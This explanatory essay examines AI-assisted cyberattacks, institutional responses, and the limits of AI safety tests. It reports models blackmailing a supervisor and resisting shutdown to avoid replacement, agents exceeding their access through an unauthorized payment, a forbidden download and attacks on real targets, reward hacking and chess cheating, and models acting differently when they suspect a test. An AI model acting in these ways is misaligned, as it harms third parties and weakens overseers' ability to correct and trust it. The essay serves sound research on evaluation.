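Cyberattacks test whether institutions can adapt. On November 24, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

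This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenses against ordinary crime also work against AI-assisted crime, but those defenses help only the organizations that use them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate, and many of the breaches probably involved AI. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). Many of the targets had still not taken well-known precautions, although the attackers had adopted AI within months.

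Institutions also need to know when something has gone wrong. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about two thirds in three months, so a government that hears about incidents three months late is preparing for an older generation of AI. Bernardi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments require companies to report incidents.

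American institutions have begun to respond with laws that predate advanced AI. In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

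On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

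These cases show that society responds to AI and that it can begin to do so without a new institution. They are weaker evidence that the response will be adequate, since a subpoena obtains information and filing a lawsuit doesn't stop anyone from training a model. They also can't show whether a government would still act if it no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes, because no government is in that position today.

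The conclusion that automation will gradually disempower people is weaker if we allow for resistance and new rules. Voters, workers and courts can still limit automation, but they may have less leverage the longer they wait.

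## Experiments that offer the model few options

Researchers can experiment on existing AI models, though not on a society that no longer needs workers. They often invent a situation, such as a company about to replace its AI assistant, and record what a model does in it. In some of these experiments, models resorted to blackmail or kept working when they should have shut down.

The model can act only within the situation the researchers wrote. A typical scenario offers a few possible actions and nobody to consult, and the surroundings don't react to what the model does. The test is itself a closed world, which can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

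### How missing options change a result

Suppose an office assistant learns that a manager plans to replace it. In a real company, it would appeal to another manager 90% of the time, accept the decision 9% of the time, and threaten the manager 1% of the time. A researcher then writes a scenario with no other manager in it. If the model splits its choices between the two remaining options in the same proportion as before, it makes threats

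0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 10%

of the time. The rate is ten times as high, although the model is the same. Strong pressure to reach a goal can raise it further. If the instructions make the model a ninth as likely to accept the decision, the two options are equally likely and the rate is 50%.

Real models may not follow these proportions, but the example shows that such a test measures how a model chooses between threatening and giving in when those are its only options. How often it would make threats in actual use also depends on how often it would have no better option.

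Leaving out an option can also hide harm. If the assistant's most likely misdeed is leaking confidential files, it will get a perfect score in a scenario that has no files.

### The blackmail scenario

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports that other developers' models also resorted to blackmail in this scenario.

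They then varied the scenario to find out why. Possible causes included the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans. To remove the conflict, they gave the model no explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have the same goals but perform better. Most models still blackmailed the executive, so a conflict over goals wasn't necessary for blackmail.

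The models' written reasoning suggested several motives. Some models wrote that they had been good for the company, so replacing them must be bad for it. Others questioned the description of the new model or appealed directly to the importance of self-preservation. Lynch and colleagues thought the behavior probably came from a combination of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

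These variations changed the model's reasons for acting but didn't give it a better way to respond. The scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that Lynch and colleagues acknowledge this closed-world assumption in the study's supplementary materials. Someone who hears only that an AI blackmailed its supervisor won't know about the assumption.

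Gomez (2025) added an outside channel to the scenario through which the models could raise concerns, and they then resorted to blackmail much less often. This suggests that the lack of alternatives contributed substantially to the original rates. As a practical remedy, a company could set up such a channel before giving an AI access to its email, with someone required to read the complaints and authorized to pause a decision.

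The result doesn't show that the models are harmless, because a real company may not have such a channel, and a model might expect the reviewer to rule against it. Adding the channel to the scenario weakens the conclusion that models threatened with replacement will turn to blackmail, but not the narrower conclusion that many models of 2025 would do so if they saw no other way to avoid being replaced.

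### Tests of shutdown

The off-switch argument is about whether an AI has reason to let people switch it off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, tested whether existing models would let people do so. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it answered further problems anyway.

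*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

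The models had two instructions and couldn't follow both. An employee in that position could ask a supervisor which one mattered more, but the test contained nobody to ask.

Researchers at Google DeepMind examined this explanation in a similar test with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions only warned the model that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, it complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. In the other runs, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work, and often included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

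The DeepMind researchers then clarified that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained what the model had to do to comply. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. The same instructions worked every time with o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The researchers also removed the conflict by asking for shutdown only after the model had finished its problems, and all three models complied every time.

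This is good evidence against the claim that these models resisted because they wanted to survive. A survival drive should have been most apparent when the model faced permanent replacement, and should also have appeared after the math was done. The models could still have a mild preference for survival that clear instructions outweighed.

However, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its work still fits the theory of instrumental convergence, which doesn't require a wish to live for its own sake. Clear instructions solve the problem in cases the designers have thought of, but designers can't list every way a task might conflict with what people want. The disagreement is therefore about whether models can reliably apply a general rule, such as never resisting correction, in situations nobody foresaw. If they can, this kind of resistance is manageable, but otherwise developers have to name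 each forbidden act and will miss some.

Grok 4's results are a reason for caution, because it resisted shutdown most of the time despite two fairly clear instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that most of the problem lay with this one model out of thirteen, that a single study of a single task can't support broad conclusions, and that no model in the test was about to cause significant harm. The first point holds only for the versions of the test that included an instruction about shutdown. Without one, the three most capable models all usually resisted, and developers can't assume that every user will include one.

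When the instructions are clear, these tests no longer support the conclusion that AI models fight for their survival, so the verdict on that conclusion is "dissolves". They still support the conclusion that a model may resist shutdown to complete its task, but less strongly.

### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) think that much of the research on whether AI models pursue hidden goals has the same kinds of faults as attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words. Enthusiasm for the research lasted until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and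 that many of Nim's longest "sentences" were repeated demands for food or tickling.

Summerfield and colleagues object that researchers have relied too much on anecdotes, often omitted control conditions, failed to specify what would count as evidence, and described models' behavior in terms of human motives. For instance, one experiment on whether models hide their abilities told some models to give wrong answers and others to give right ones. The first group did worse, but that shows only that models follow instructions. A scenario that leaves a model only one effective way to reach its goal may prompt it in much the same way as an instruction.

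Definitions can also inflate a result. In a study of whether models cheat at chess, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 74% of its matches, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as strong evidence. But the study also defined unexpected moves as cheating, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so playing badly could count as cheating.

They propose comparing shutdown tests with a more innocent case, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also given information that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, yet the structure would resemble that of a test in which a model wavers between finishing its task and shutting down.

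This comparison helps show why a model resists, but the two cases have different consequences. A model that controls a power station and can't decide whether to shut down is dangerous even if its only fault is confusion. The critique therefore mainly weakens claims about models' motives and how often they would misbehave. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

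### Rare choices at scale

Even if harmful choices are very rare, their number can be large when many people use the same model. The expected number per day is

N × s × h

where N is the number of tasks that models carry out in a day, s is the share of tasks that put a model in a dangerous situation, and h is the chance that it then makes a harmful choice. With a billion tasks, one dangerous situation in a million, and a 1% chance of a harmful choice, there would be ten harmful choices a day. A contrived scenario estimates h for one kind of situation. It provides no information about s, so it can neither establish nor rule out that the total is large.

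The choice of situations can greatly change how often incidents appear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 records. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million records.

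Neither rate applies directly to ordinary use. In the security tests, models were instructed to break into systems and ran without the safeguards of a released product, while in many of the 481 million records, the model probably had no opportunity to do such harm. But the search is a better guide to frequency than a single scenario because it also counts the uneventful cases.

### When outputs become inputs

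Most tests end after the model answers or completes a short task. In use, the model's answer changes the world, and its later inputs reflect that change. *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026) studies how this feedback can cause harm without further training.

Pan considers a system that pursues a proxy R, such as the popularity of its posts, and has a harmful side effect S, such as their hostility. The state of the world is w₀ at the start and wₙ after n rounds. Pan calls the outcome in-context reward hacking if both have increased:

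R(wₙ) > R(w₀) and S(wₙ) > S(w₀)

A test that stops at w₀ can't detect this.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts about 100 news topics. After each round, another model judged whether the new post was more engaging than the previous one, and GPT-4 then tried to improve on the winner. The posts became more engaging over time, but also more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic language reduced the increase in toxicity but didn't eliminate it. When Pan repeated the original experiment with three Claude 3 models, the larger models' posts were more engaging and more toxic.

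Obstacles can have a similar effect. Pan gave models simulated errands, such as paying a bill, and made some of their actions fail with an error message. In one case, a model with too little money in one account used another without permission. Models completed more tasks as they worked around errors, but also broke important constraints more often.

To see how much a short test can miss, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on its first attempt, and the chance doubles after each error. A test with a single attempt finds a problem 1% of the time. If three errors occur, the chance of at least one violation is

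1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92) ≈ 14%

The surroundings don't need to be hostile for this to happen. They only need to respond.

Pan's experiments used models that are several generations old, so the size of the effects may have changed. Feedback loops have also appeared in released products. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney became hostile to one user after finding that user's posts about it online, and declared its love for another after a long conversation. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. Pan adds that feedback loops later led to misbehavior by xAI's chatbot Grok and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

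Pan recommends testing models over more rounds, with more kinds of feedback and with unusual events such as failed actions. Each recommendation adds something that tests normally leave out. For example, an evaluator could let simulated customers complain and simulated colleagues answer questions, then check whether the model's behavior improved or deteriorated over a simulated week.

### Misbehavior that nobody scripted

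In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports on its agents' misbehavior under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, the company had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

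In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it was acting properly, and the model went ahead. The cases Forlini describes arose during testing and internal work, before any customer was involved, but the websites and the wallet were real. Nobody had designed these situations to leave misconduct as the only option. The agents could presumably have stopped and reported that they couldn't complete the task.

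These cases partly address the complaint about contrived scenarios, because they show some agents overstepping their authority in settings that nobody arranged to provoke it. They don't show how often this happens, because the reports describe only failures, and OpenAI missed some of those for months. Of the four cases from June that it disclosed in mid-October, it didn't learn of three until August or September.

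Closed tests may even have helped cause the problem. In the hospital case, the automated grader didn't consistently treat the behavior as a fault. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that the July hack by OpenAI's models may have had a similar origin. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right ignores everything else the model did. If a grader misses cheating, it rewards it, and training then makes cheating more likely.

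### When the model assumes a closed world

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task and acted against real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by somebody outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

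In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Here the model itself made a closed-world assumption by treating everyone it met as part of the exercise.

In the four earlier incidents at Anthropic, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so the models could have made an honest mistake. That may not fully explain the behavior, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar behavior in other companies' models. They advise treating misconduct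 in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real, since a model that acts harmfully whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if that belief is never wrong.

Suspicion of a test may explain some of the models' behavior in the blackmail and shutdown experiments, but that is less reassuring now that models have acted against real people because of the same suspicion.

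### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. This may not change how they behave, so researchers also need to know whether it does.

In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for such an effect by examining the model's internal workings. In 43% of the audit records, investigators found awareness of being tested that they could link to a specific choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic reported little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

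*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a related model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, using a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same addition made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also hardly ever cheated on most of the tasks in a benchmark designed to tempt models, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test. The results are tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 can appear more honest than it is when a test of honesty is easy to recognize as a test.

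Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated mistaken beliefs about what the test was measuring.

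To test whether this caused the difference, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling them the test's true purpose substantially improved their results, and giving them a false purpose made their results substantially worse. A model that mistakes a warning for an obstacle it is supposed to overcome may proceed despite it. Gemini's reasoning similarly raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The effect of stating a test's purpose may also help explain peralice's result, because the added sentence told Fable 5.2 what the benchmark was measuring.

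The direction of the error therefore depends on what the model infers the tester wants, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin to every result. They can compare test results with behavior in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, or vary the apparent purpose of a test and see whether the behavior changes. Monitoring a model in use could also catch some of what a test missed, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs in pre-release tests that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

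Making tests more realistic can be dangerous, as the incidents of 2026 showed. UK AISI paused its riskiest security tests after July, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests. OpenAI has cut its models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. These measures protect outsiders but make the tests less like the world where people use the models. Evaluators can partly compensate by simulating people and institutions that respond, although a capable model may notice that they are simulated.

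There is less evidence that today's models are prone to blackmail or rebellion when tests give them better options and clear instructions. Passing tests is also weaker evidence that a model is safe, since the tests may leave out the feedback, opportunities or uncertainty about what is real that lead to harm in use.
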